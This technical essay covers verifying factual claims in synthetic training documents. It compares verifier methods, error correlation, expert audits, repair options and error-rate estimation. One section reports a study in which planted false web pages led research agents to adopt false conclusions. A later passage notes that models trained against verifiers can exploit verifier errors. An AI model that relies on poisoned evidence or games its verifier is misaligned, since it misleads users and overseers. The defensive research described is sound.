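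Rao and Callison-Burch argue that LLM-AggreFact mostly tests whether a model can find a matching passage. When they had GPT-4o mini explain its verdicts, it combined evidence much less often than it matched a single passage, and it rarely checked a claim step by step. However, they kept only explanations that led to the labelled answer, which probably removed many difficult cases. Textbook chapters and research reports often draw on several passages, so benchmark scores may still overstate how well verifiers do on them.

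### Whether several verifiers help

A panel of verifiers helps most when its members make different mistakes. Suppose three verifiers each catch 67% of bad claims and wrongly flag 11% of good ones. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would catch about 75% and wrongly flag about 3%. If they all failed on the same claims, the vote would do no better than a single verifier.

GauntletScore's gain was small. On the full test set, it beat Reader A by 1.7 points of balanced accuracy and Reader B by 2.2. Without the AggreFact-CNN dataset, those leads fell to 0.9 and 1.3 points. On the smaller sample, it beat Reader C by 0.4 points, which could be due to chance.

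The panel also caught slightly fewer unsupported claims than Reader C, because it counts evidence against a claim only when two readers agree. Agreement was more useful for accepting claims. When Readers A and B were both highly confident that a claim was supported, it was also labeled as supported 98.7% of the time. About a fifth of all claims were accepted this way.

Verifiers on a panel can share many mistakes even if they also make different ones. Jev and Astra disagreed on 75 of the 495 claims that Do Rosario and Atef tested, with Jev right on 41 and Astra on 34. The published rates imply that both verifiers disagreed with the label on about 66 other claims, three times as many as independent errors would produce. Wrong labels probably explain part of this overlap, since two good verifiers will both disagree with a wrong label.

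Asking one model repeatedly can work as well as a more elaborate procedure. Pavlíček and colleagues had the 9-billion-parameter model judge each claim five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and took the majority verdict. This raised its correct verdicts from 186 to 196 out of 300.

They also tested a "Tribunal", in which two copies of the model proposed quotations for and against the claim and a third checked them. On its own, the Tribunal returned only 164 correct verdicts, largely because it often abstained. Using the single model's verdict whenever the Tribunal abstained raised the total to 195, about the same as the vote and at a similar cost.

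An auditor from another model family did not make the Tribunal's decisions more reliable or more independent. That result comes from one auditor and one set of claims, so mixing families might still help in other cases.

Larger models don't necessarily gain more from voting, which can add little when the models are already strong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), a majority vote of three frontier models scored 94.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 93.8% for the best single model. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the vote scored 87.0% and the best single model 87.8%. Neither test involves checking a claim against a source.

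### Shared errors and self-preference

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison by Kim and co-workers (not the team that built HALLMARK). In one collection of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. This agreement was higher when the models came from the same developer and when both were accurate.

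Goel and colleagues (2025) found that a judge model gives another model higher scores the more similar their mistakes are. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. In a synthetic corpus, the danger is that the verifier may find the generator's errors plausible. Better models could make fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be harder for other models to catch.

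Models also tend to prefer their own writing. Pavlíček and colleagues cite evidence of this from judgments of summary quality. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* discusses FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that combines scores from several judge models, and describes the same concern about judges favoring their own model family.

Neither finding shows how many more unsupported claims a verifier passes when it comes from the same model family as the generator. Preferring a summary's style is different from overlooking a wrong date when the source is in the prompt. The work on shared errors compared models answering the same questions, and Goel and co-workers did not test pairing a generator with a verifier.

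Choosing a verifier from a different model family from the generator is an easy precaution, but a developer should still measure the verifier's catch rate on the generator's own output. People can label a sample of that output by checking its claims against the sources. Verifiers from the generator's family and from other families can then judge the same claims, so the developer can compare their catch rates directly. The verifiers should not see one another's verdicts, because models tend to conform to answers they are shown.

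## Checking claims against the wider literature

A verifier that reads only the cited source will pass a sentence that accurately reports a bad source. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, point out that a source may be outdated, disputed or hand-picked from several that disagree. One claim they looked at is that ADHD drugs do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study supports this, but a 2024 study with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The later study covered a broader range of illness, so it qualifies the claim more than it refutes it. A reader would still want to know about the later study, which a check against the 2011 study alone would miss.

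Other sentences have no citation, often because the generator drew on several documents. One report called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects under changing conditions. A specialist read recent surveys of the field, found no agreement on this, and marked the claim inconclusive.

*CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) separates three requirements: the claim has a citation, the cited text supports the claim, and the source is the right one to rely on when other sources contradict it. Testing the third requires searching beyond the document's own references.

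### How SAFE searches

SAFE, which Wei and co-workers introduced in 2024, checks each atomic claim using Google searches. For the claim that the Aldmere Bridge opened in 1932, a model might first search for "Aldmere Bridge opening year". It receives snippets, the short extracts shown under each search result, and writes another query based on them. After a fixed number of searches, the model decides whether the collected snippets support the claim.

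Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, objected that SAFE runs as many searches for a famous date as for an obscure one. Their system, also called FIRE, lets the model answer as soon as it is confident, even before searching. The figures below come from their totals for 559 claims.

| Method | Model | Cost per claim | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4o | 1.7 cents | 30 seconds |
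| SAFE | GPT-4o mini | 0.6 cents | 27 seconds |
| FIRE | GPT-4o | 0.7 cents | 8 seconds |
| FIRE | GPT-4o mini | 0.06 cents | 8 seconds |

With GPT-4o, SAFE caught 60% to 77% of the false claims in three test collections and wrongly flagged 10% to 20% of the true ones. FIRE caught 54% to 71% of the false claims. When Xie and colleagues turned off FIRE's search, its catch rate fell from 71% to 54% on one collection but barely changed on the other two, probably because those two mostly tested common knowledge.

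That result is a poor reason to skip searches when checking synthetic documents, because models are least reliable on obscure facts. But searching doesn't guarantee good evidence. Of 135 wrong verdicts that Xie and colleagues examined, 16 came from the model's faulty memory and 30 from missing or inaccurate evidence. One web page gave the number of mammal species in the Amazon as more than 430, when the correct figure was 427.

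### How DeepFact-Eval searches

Snippets work best when some page states the fact in one sentence. Claims in research reports often depend on a method or a table deep inside a paper, or on several papers together. DeepFact-Eval, the verifier that Huang and colleagues built for such reports, works through these steps:

1. It reads the whole report to establish what the claim means in context.
2. It plans up to five varied searches to cover the relevant literature.
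3. It retrieves the documents and has a cheaper model summarize them.
4. It writes follow-up questions for each document, to recover details that the summary left out.
5. If the evidence is still too thin, it searches once more. Otherwise it gives a verdict and its reasons.

Suppose a report states that tolls on the Aldmere Bridge halved traffic within a year. A snippet might confirm that traffic fell by half, but DeepFact-Eval could check which months the traffic study compared and find that the bridge was closed for repairs during some of them.

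Other recent agents have more tools. The one in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) can search the web, search scholarly databases or run code over up to eight rounds. Running code is better for checking a claim about a calculation, since the answer may not be on any page.

### Specialists and the hidden test claims

Evaluating any of these verifiers requires knowing which claims are sound, and Huang and colleagues tested whether specialists could judge that. They recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health, each with a peer-reviewed first-author paper in the area. The students wrote their own research questions, which AI research systems answered with long reports. Each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking, then judged about 40 sentences per report, mostly sentences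 that were central to the argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

About a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. To make a false one, the researchers took a real sentence from a report and introduced an error of a kind that research systems make. For example, they:

- swapped two papers, so that each got credit for the other's finding
- changed a resistance gene's frequency from about one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300
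- turned "among the factors" that predict listening scores into "the primary factor"

The sound claims used as tests were narrow statements with citations. A model and then a person confirmed that the source supported each one. In the final test set, 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false and 23 were sound. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. When the researchers later revealed the answers, the specialists agreed with 99.3% of them.

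Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, because most of the claims were false. The specialists' main problem was therefore accepting false claims. If the score only distinguishes supported from unsupported claims, they missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors, depending on how many of their mistakes were on sound claims.

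The planted errors were subtle, so 60.8% is not an estimate of how often specialists misjudge ordinary sentences. Some of the errors also tested attention more than expertise, since a specialist who knows that two findings are real can easily miss that the report credits them to the wrong papers. But generators do make this kind of mistake, and the specialists had a strong incentive to catch it.

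### Auditing disputes

Huang and colleagues then tried a procedure they call audit-then-score. A model judges every claim. When it disagrees with the recorded label, it submits its own verdict with evidence, and an auditor compares that argument with the existing one. If the new argument is stronger, the auditor changes the label. The researchers then score the model against the revised labels.

The same specialists acted as auditors. They did not know how good each model was, and the instructions warned them that both the model and their own earlier labels contained errors.

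| Round | Model raising disputes | Hidden claims judged correctly | Claims needing expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

The specialists combined SmolAgents' judgment with their own rather than simply deferring to it, and were right on 80% of the hidden claims. Huang and colleagues' breakdown of the decisions, which matches the first audit, implies that the model alone was right on about 73%. When the model was right and a specialist had been wrong, the specialist switched four times out of five, and specialists who had been right when the model was wrong kept their answer about as often.

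Both were wrong on 11% of the hidden claims, and the audit could not correct any of these errors because the two agreed and so no dispute was raised. A stronger model in a later round could still expose some of them, which helps to explain why accuracy kept rising.

The study had no comparison group that rechecked its labels without seeing a model's arguments, so some of the gain may come from checking the same claims three more times. I doubt this accounts for most of the 30-point rise, but the experiment can't rule it out.

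The benchmark's 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert time, or about 25 minutes per claim. The researchers labelled some of these claims themselves. On the test set, nearly two thirds of the expert effort went into the first round, before any audit.

### Accuracy against SAFE and a general research agent

The table compares verifiers on the 621 test sentences, using the labels from the last audit. All but the last row use GPT-4.1. The catch and false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. Huang and colleagues treat the cost of the snippet-based methods, SAFE and FIRE, as negligible.

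| Verifier | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 80% | 59% | – |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 59% | 42% | – |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 22% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten at a time | 76.3% | 56% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 76% | 12% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% | – |

DeepFact-Eval beat SAFE by 27.5 points and GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, by 14.3. SAFE tends to reject a sentence when the snippets it retrieves don't contain the evidence, and it scored below the 61% that a verifier would get by passing everything. GPT-Researcher errs in the other direction, accepting sources that are on topic but don't establish the claim, so it passes more than three quarters of the unsupported sentences.

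SAFE's false alarms are partly due to the scoring. SAFE checks atomic claims, and a sentence failed if any of its claims failed. If SAFE wrongly flags 20% of sound claims, as it did on one of Xie and colleagues' collections, a sound sentence with four independent claims has a 59% chance of failing.

At the sentence rates in the table, if 5% of sentences are unsupported, about 7% of SAFE's flags would be correct, compared with 34% for DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5.

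DeepFact-Eval also had an advantage that is hard to quantify, because it raised the disputes in the last two audits. Where a specialist accepted its challenge, the final label matches its verdict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the verifiers used to challenge it. DeepFact-Eval's lead over GPT-Researcher is probably real, but it may be smaller than 14 points.

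The method's cost limits how widely it can be used. Checking every claim in a report with 364 claims, the average in the *DEER* evaluation, would cost about $420 with DeepFact-Eval, assuming one check per claim. Checking ten related claims together lowers the cost to about $76, but the catch rate drops from 76% to 56%. SAFE with GPT-4o would cost about $6. These prices are for models from 2024 and 2025, and Huang and colleagues don't report how long each claim takes to check.

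*CompareDR* saves money by checking only claims that could change the overall judgment of a report. Its verifier opens the cited pages first and runs a limited extra search only if needed.

### Using human spot checks as the standard

A developer who tests a verifier on a small sample labelled by people has the same problem with wrong labels as the benchmarks, even if those people are specialists. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 90 of 200 specialist labels in ExpertQA. New specialists judged 30 of the disputed claims without seeing the original label or DeepFact-Eval's verdict, and their judgments matched DeepFact-Eval's on 28.

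This problem becomes serious when people have to find the evidence themselves instead of only comparing a claim with a short passage they are given.

Developers can test human checkers as Huang and colleagues did, by planting known errors among the claims. They should also include more than 23 sound claims, because 23 are too few to estimate how often a specialist rejects good text. Agreement between two checkers is a weak substitute, since Huang and colleagues found in a pilot that a second annotator from a slightly different field tended to defer to the first.

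Reviewers' time is also better spent resolving disagreements with the verifier than labeling claims from scratch. Showing them the verifier's evidence improves their labels but biases them toward the verifier's conclusions, so the final measurement should use planted errors, whose correct labels don't depend on any verifier. Because the audit covers only disagreements, someone should recheck a random sample of the claims on which reviewer and verifier agreed.

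### Copies that look like confirmation

Five pages that agree may provide only one piece of evidence if they all rely on the same source. If a bridge's owner issues a press release with the wrong opening year and five news sites reprint it, a verifier that counts pages will rate the wrong year as very likely correct.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had all passed a check of the final answer. Of these, 33.2% still relied on several pages that traced back to the same origin, and another 12.5% ignored a conflict between sources.

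Zhao and colleagues test for independence by checking where each supporting page got its information. A claim passes only if its support comes from at least two separate origins. A judge then looks for conflicts among the sources and checks whether the answer attributes each side to its sources and weighs their authority and dates. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to apply the full series of tests, and it was correct on 83.9% of their benchmark examples.

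Requiring two origins would be too strict for a corpus. The engineer's log may be the only original record of when the bridge opened, and it is better evidence than any number of newspapers. Tracing pages to their origin is still useful, because the verifier then counts the log once and the press release once, however many pages repeat them.

*AutoVerifier* (2026) gives less weight to sources that overlap heavily. It also follows citation links from a study to later rebuttals and follow-up work, which might lead a verifier from the 2011 ADHD study to the 2024 one. *OpenFC* (2026) explicitly tells its agent to look for evidence on both sides and lets it report that the evidence conflicts. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives agents written guidance based on human fact-checkers' methods, including a mandatory search for counter-evidence.

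### Pages written by models

Some of the pages a verifier finds are themselves synthetic. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI search engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran an AI-text detector on the pages the engines cited. The detector classed about 16% of the pages it could read as machine-written. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot.

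The true share is probably higher. The detector made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites known for publishing machine-written text. More than a quarter of the cited pages were unreadable to the software, some because they were PDFs.

A machine-written page can be accurate and still not be independent of the document under review. If a generator gives the wrong year for the bridge's opening, a web page written by the same model may contain the same error, and the verifier will treat it as confirmation. A developer who publishes a synthetic corpus can create this problem directly, because a later search may return the corpus itself.

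The developer should exclude its own published documents from the search. For older facts, it can also restrict the search to pages published before language models were widely used. *OpenFC* already gives its agent a cutoff date for evidence, but a cutoff would also hide later corrections.

### False pages

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested what happens when a research agent finds a credible-looking page that supports a false conclusion. They added the pages only to the agents' search results, not to the public web. Across six combinations of agent software and model, no report adopted the false conclusions when the pages were absent, but 54.7% did when a single false page was available. Adding more pages made little further difference.

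Five models with search tools had judged every one of these pages misleading, but the researchers had discarded or rewritten any page that fewer than five flagged. The result therefore doesn't show how often such verifiers catch false pages in general.

Three of the five models also powered the agents, and those agents still adopted many of the false conclusions. So a model can recognize that a page is false when asked about it directly and still rely on it when writing a report.

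Zhu and colleagues had an agent check the finished report claim by claim. With one widely used agent system, this cut the adoption rate from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. The checking agent searched the same collection, including the false page, so it could be misled too. Instructing the system to verify evidence during the research also helped, but for one of the three models, combining the two measures worked less well than using either alone.

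DeepFact-Eval also reasons from pages it gathers, and Huang and colleagues did not test it with false pages. A developer who uses such a verifier should have it check the central claim of any decisive page separately, with a new search that excludes that page and its copies. If nothing else supports the claim, the verifier should mark it unresolved.

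## Deciding what to keep, repair or drop

Suppose a generator writes a long history of the Aldmere Bridge with 200 claims, of which 10 (5%) are false. A verifier checks them and matches the average rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured for their Readers A and B, catching 67% of false claims and wrongly flagging 11% of true ones. It flags about 7 of the 10 false claims and 21 of the 190 true ones, so only a quarter of its roughly 28 flags are right, and about 3 false claims pass.

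The strictest rule would drop any document with a flagged claim. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of 11% per claim, a wholly true document with 200 claims has a 0.89²⁰⁰ chance of passing, or about 1 in 13 billion. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.35% for half of such documents to pass. In practice, false alarms cluster in documents that are hard to check, so a few more would pass, but the rule would still discard almost the whole corpus.

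A limit on the number of flags works better, but only for catching documents much worse than the example. A wholly true document gets 22 flags on average and the example gets 28, and chance alone shifts either number by four or five. A document with 20% false claims would get about 44. Dropping every document with more than 35 flags would remove about 97% of documents with 20% false claims, 5% of documents like the example and fewer than 1% of wholly true ones. The developer can therefore use the count to detect that a generator went badly wrong, perhaps because it received the wrong source passages. The count can't distinguish a document with ten errors from one with none, so the developer has to decide most cases claim by claim.

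Across 100,000 documents like the example, the verifier flags 2.8 million claims and misses 330,000 false ones. Deleting every flagged claim lowers the share of false claims from 5% to 1.9%, but also removes 2.1 million true claims.

### What to do with a flagged claim

The table gives the expected result of each option for the example document. The rewriting row assumes, for illustration, that a rewrite corrects 80% of the false claims it is applied to and introduces errors into 5% of the true ones. The human review row assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes.

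| Action | False claims left | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10 | 0 |
| Delete flagged claims | 3.3 | 20.9 |
| Rewrite flagged claims from evidence | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Hedge flagged claims | 10, of which 6.7 hedged | 0, but 20.9 weakened |
| Have a person review each flag | 3.3 | 0 |
| Drop the document | 0 | 190 |

Rewriting leaves 2.4 more false claims than deletion does, but also 25 more true ones, including those it corrected. On these assumptions, deletion is better only if one false claim does more harm than about ten true claims do good.

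Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured this trade-off on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. They split the answers into 7,926 claims, and a verifier marked 3,014 for repair. One version of their system deleted these claims, another replaced each with the closest source text, and a third had a model rewrite each one. Replacements and rewrites had to pass a check, which looked for numbers, dates and names absent from the source and then ran the verifier again. If a rewrite failed, the system tried the closest source text, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim.

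| Action | Claims kept | Answers still judged to contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 70.5% |

The last column comes from Llama-3.1-70B. Two other judge models ranked the options in the same order but gave very different rates, and all three labelled as faulty at least 74% of the answers that people had marked clean. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. This measure also favours deletion, because a shorter answer contains less for a judge to mark as faulty.

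One claim in the study combined an unsupported arrest date with a correct statement that the woman could face 15 years in prison. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept the possible prison term. Replacing a claim with source text sometimes failed in a way the figures don't show. In one answer, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu, and this was counted as keeping the claim.

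Rewriting can add new errors. In a study by Mulakkayala and colleagues, a further check rejected 773 of the model's 1,686 proposed rewrites (46%). Some of the rejected rewrites may have been harmless, and the study did not count the errors in those that passed. The system also edited 84% of the answers that people had marked clean, because only 40% of the verifier's flags matched an error that people had marked. About 17% of the claims in this material contained such an error. If only 5% did, about 14% of the same verifier's flags would be correct.

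A model repairs a claim better when the prompt explains what is wrong with it. *VeriTaS* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to correct about 32,000 false or misleading claims, and gave them an explanation of the error in each. When a group of models checked the corrections, only 0.6% clearly failed, though the group could not agree on another 9.9%. A developer can provide similar guidance by including the contradicting passage in the repair prompt. If the verifier found no evidence for or against the claim, the model has no basis for a correction, so deletion is safer.

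### Limiting the damage from repairs

*When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) describes a repair method for financial questions that makes an edit only when it expects a gain. Trial edits supply a recovery rate, r, which is how often an edit fixes a wrong answer, and a damage rate, d, which is how often it spoils a right one. Applied to a flagged claim with probability p of being false, this reasoning favors an edit when

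p·r > (1 − p)·d

In the bridge example p is 24%, so edits must fix false claims at least three times as often as they spoil true ones. A developer can measure both rates by running the repair model on claims with known answers.

Small edits are easier to control. *RINI* (2026) describes a system that revises research proposals by making at most four local replacements in each. A program checks that each passage to be replaced appears exactly once in the original and that the edit stays within set limits. If any edit breaks these rules, the system keeps the original text. For training documents, the developer should also run the verifier on the edited sentence and its neighbors, because deleting "the ferry closed in 1934" can leave a later "two years after that" without a date.

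Repeated rewrites are risky, however. If a rewritten claim is still false, it has a 33% chance of passing the verifier. Allowing three attempts raises that chance to 70%, assuming the verdicts are independent, and so selects for errors that the verifier misses. Reinforcement learning creates a similar pressure when a model earns rewards for answers that a verifier accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such verifiers and concluded that errors which a model can learn to exploit do more damage than random ones, sometimes even when they are rare at first. Allowing one rewrite, then deleting the claim if it fails again, avoids most of this problem.

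Repairing single sentences may not restore a document's argument. In *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes fact-checking articles, revises weakly supported drafts and repairs their citations. Its citation precision was higher than a baseline system's (0.34 against 0.22), but its articles agreed less with articles written by people (0.25 against 0.30). The two systems differ in many ways, so the repairs may not have caused the lower agreement.

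Preventing unsupported claims during generation may work better than repairing them afterwards. In a small test of 63 tasks, *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) compared three ways of repairing cited reports. All three made the reports more faithful to their sources by about the same amount, but lowered citation recall. In a separate test, showing the generator more of the retrieved sources while it wrote raised faithfulness by 0.135 and used about 235 extra tokens.

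### Hedging, human review and dropping documents

Hedging would change "The bridge opened in 1932" to "The bridge may have opened in 1932". In the example, three quarters of the hedges would cast doubt on true claims, and the false claims would still give the wrong year. A repair prompt in *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) forbids changing an exact date or total to "approximately" or "unverified". That is a good default for claims a verifier flags. A hedge belongs in the text when the evidence itself is uncertain, and it should then state the disagreement, as in "The county history gives 1932, but the engineer's log gives 1934."

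People can't review every flag at this scale. Huang and colleagues' specialists needed 25 minutes per claim, and at that rate 2.8 million flags would take more than a million hours. Even at one minute each, they would take 46,000 hours, and three quarters of that time would be spent on true claims. Reviewers should see only the flags where a mistake would do the most harm.

Dropping the document makes sense when one fault affects all of it, such as a retracted source or passages about a different bridge. Otherwise the developer loses 190 true claims to remove 10 false ones.

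### Adding a second verifier

Two verifiers that each miss 33% of false claims will both miss 0.33², or 11%, if their misses are independent. If the misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate and ρ the correlation. With ρ at 0.5 the result is 22%, so the second verifier catches only a third of what the first one missed. The table applies the same correlation to false alarms and shows the results for the 200-claim document.

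| Rule | Correlation | False claims missed | True claims flagged | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | – | 3.3 | 20.9 | 24% |
| Either flag counts | 0 | 1.1 | 39.5 | 18% |
| Either flag counts | 0.5 | 2.2 | 30.2 | 21% |
| Both must flag | 0 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 66% |
| Both must flag | 0.5 | 4.4 | 11.6 | 33% |

If a claim is flagged whenever either verifier flags it, the false-alarm rate rises from 11% for one verifier to 21% if their errors are independent, or to 16% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The increase is smaller with correlated errors only because the second verifier adds less information.

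A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for two models from one family. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt judged product labels, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At a correlation of 0.34, two verifiers would both miss 18% of false claims. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another and found an average correlation of 0.39.

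These correlations combine both kinds of error, so the correlation between misses alone could differ. Kohli also deliberately included many items that people disagree on, and clearer claims might produce fewer shared errors.

More verifiers add less and less. Kohli uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated ones are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

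Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges at that correlation would never raise the total above 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9% of those. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open models were worth 3.5 independent votes.

Mechanical rules can add false alarms too. GauntletScore includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. On the benchmark, the rule caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones.

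The best way to combine verifiers depends on the claim. For ordinary facts, the second verifier can check only the 28 claims that the first one flagged, and the developer can act on those that both flag. At a correlation of 0.5, this lets through one more false claim than a single verifier would, but keeps nine more true ones. For a truck limit or a drug dose, where an error could hurt someone, both verifiers should check every claim, and a flag from either one should trigger a closer look.

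### Estimating the error rate from the flags

The share of claims that a verifier flags, q, is the bottom of the precision formula, c·b + f·(1 − b). Solving for the base rate gives

b = (q − f) / (c − f)

In the example, 27.6 flags among 200 claims give a q of 13.8%. With c at 67% and f at 11%, the formula gives the true rate of 5%. The uncorrected share is nearly three times the true rate.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on disease screening. It is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f, when most claims are true. If f is 13%, the same 13.8% flag rate implies that 1.5% of claims are false. If f is 9%, it implies that 8.3% are false, and if f is above 13.8%, the formula gives a negative rate.

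*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a model labels a daily sample of posts. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. The paper's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate, and in the bridge example it is eight tenths of the measured rate.

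A verifier that misses most errors has the opposite effect and understates the fault rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge caught about a fifth of the faults in a company's customer-service conversations. The paper calculates that with a judge that weak, a reported fault rate of 10% could mean a true rate from 29% to 56%. A report of no faults would give almost no information about the true rate.

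The values of c and f must also come from the generator under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, and the 95% confidence interval excluded the true difference. A developer who switches generators and keeps the old rates could likewise misjudge which one writes more accurate documents.

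### How many claims to check by hand

People have to check some claims by hand to measure c and f, and this adds uncertainty to the estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for it. For the example verifier, the interval implies that a developer would need about 12,700 hand-checked claims to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point, even with unlimited automatic verdicts. The developer could get the same precision without the verifier by hand-checking about 1,800 random claims.

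The verifier does so badly here because errors are rare and its false-alarm rate is twice their base rate. Lee and colleagues found that hand labels alone also did better than the corrected estimate for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on model answers. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to do better.

A different method gets some value even from a weak verifier. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyze prediction-powered inference, which starts from the hand-checked error rate and adjusts it for any difference between the sample and the corpus. In its tuned form, the estimate is

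b = h + λ·(q − q′)

where h is the share of hand-checked claims that are false, q′ is the share of those same claims that the verifier flagged, and λ is a weight chosen to minimize uncertainty. For the example verifier, λ is about 0.22. If people find 5.6% false claims in a sample where the verifier flagged 15.0%, and it flagged 13.8% of the corpus, the estimate falls slightly to 5.3%. This method needs about 1,600 hand checks for the same one-point precision, so the verifier saves roughly one check in eight.

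The hand-checked claims must be a random sample of the corpus for this to work. The Rogan–Gladen formula can use a sample whose share of false claims differs from the corpus's, as long as the verifier's catch and false-alarm rates are the same in both. The formula is therefore useful for quickly comparing batches, but less suitable for the figure a developer reports for the whole corpus.

The developer can also sample flagged and unflagged claims separately. Suppose people check 500 flagged claims and 1,000 that passed, and find that 24% of the first group and 1.9% of the second are false. If 13.8% of the claims in the corpus were flagged, the overall error rate is 0.138 × 24% + 0.862 × 1.9%, or 5%, with a margin of about 0.9 points. The sample of claims that passed also gives an estimate of the error rate that would remain if the developer deleted the flagged claims.

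Small audits are much less informative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 hand-checked items per system, and the corrected difference between two systems could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 points. Claims from the same document also tend to share errors, so 1,500 claims from ten documents give much less information than 1,500 independent claims. A developer should take one or two claims from each of many documents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for this clustering by resampling whole papers rather than single items when it calculates a confidence interval.

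These margins assume that the hand labels are right, which planted errors can test.

### Weighing errors by harm and repetition

The 330,000 surviving false claims could be 330,000 separate mistakes, or 6,600 mistakes that each appear in 50 documents. Repetition is likely when a developer generates many documents from each seed, and a verifier that misses a false claim once will probably miss its copies. Software should group claims that state the same fact and check each group once. Grouping can also justify a better check, since DeepFact-Eval, at $1.16 per claim, would cost about two cents per copy for a group of 50.

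A simple priority score multiplies the chance that a claim is false by the harm it would do and the number of times it appears. A claim that passed the verifier can therefore rank above one that was flagged. A flagged claim in a single document has a 24% chance of being false, so it contributes 0.24 expected false statements. A claim that passed has only a 1.9% chance, but if it appears in 50 documents it contributes 0.95. The difference in priority is larger if the passed claim states a truck limit and the flagged one concerns the color of the railings, because an error in the truck limit would do more harm.

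The audit should also account for how often each document is repeated. Dobi and colleagues measure the share of views that go to bad posts, so a post with a thousand views counts a thousand times. In a corpus, a view corresponds to one appearance of a document in training. Dobi and colleagues sample posts more often when they have many views or a high risk score, then weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection to keep the estimate unbiased. When the measured rate jumps, they rerun the labelling on the same posts and send specialists the flagged posts that most affect the estimate before accepting the change.

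### Which records to keep

GauntletScore stores every answer from its verifiers, which let Hobbs and Hinson trace each of 29,320 verdicts to the stage that decided it without running a model again. Its reports outside the benchmark list the sources behind each verdict, the passage it relied on and any reading that a second verifier did not confirm. For a training corpus, the record for each claim should contain:

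- the original sentence, the extracted claim and their place in the document
- the identifiers and dates of the source passages
- each verifier's name, version, prompt, threshold, probability and verdict
- the passage that decided the verdict, or a note that the check did not run
- the action taken, with the text before and after any edit
- any hand label, and the claim's chance of selection for the audit

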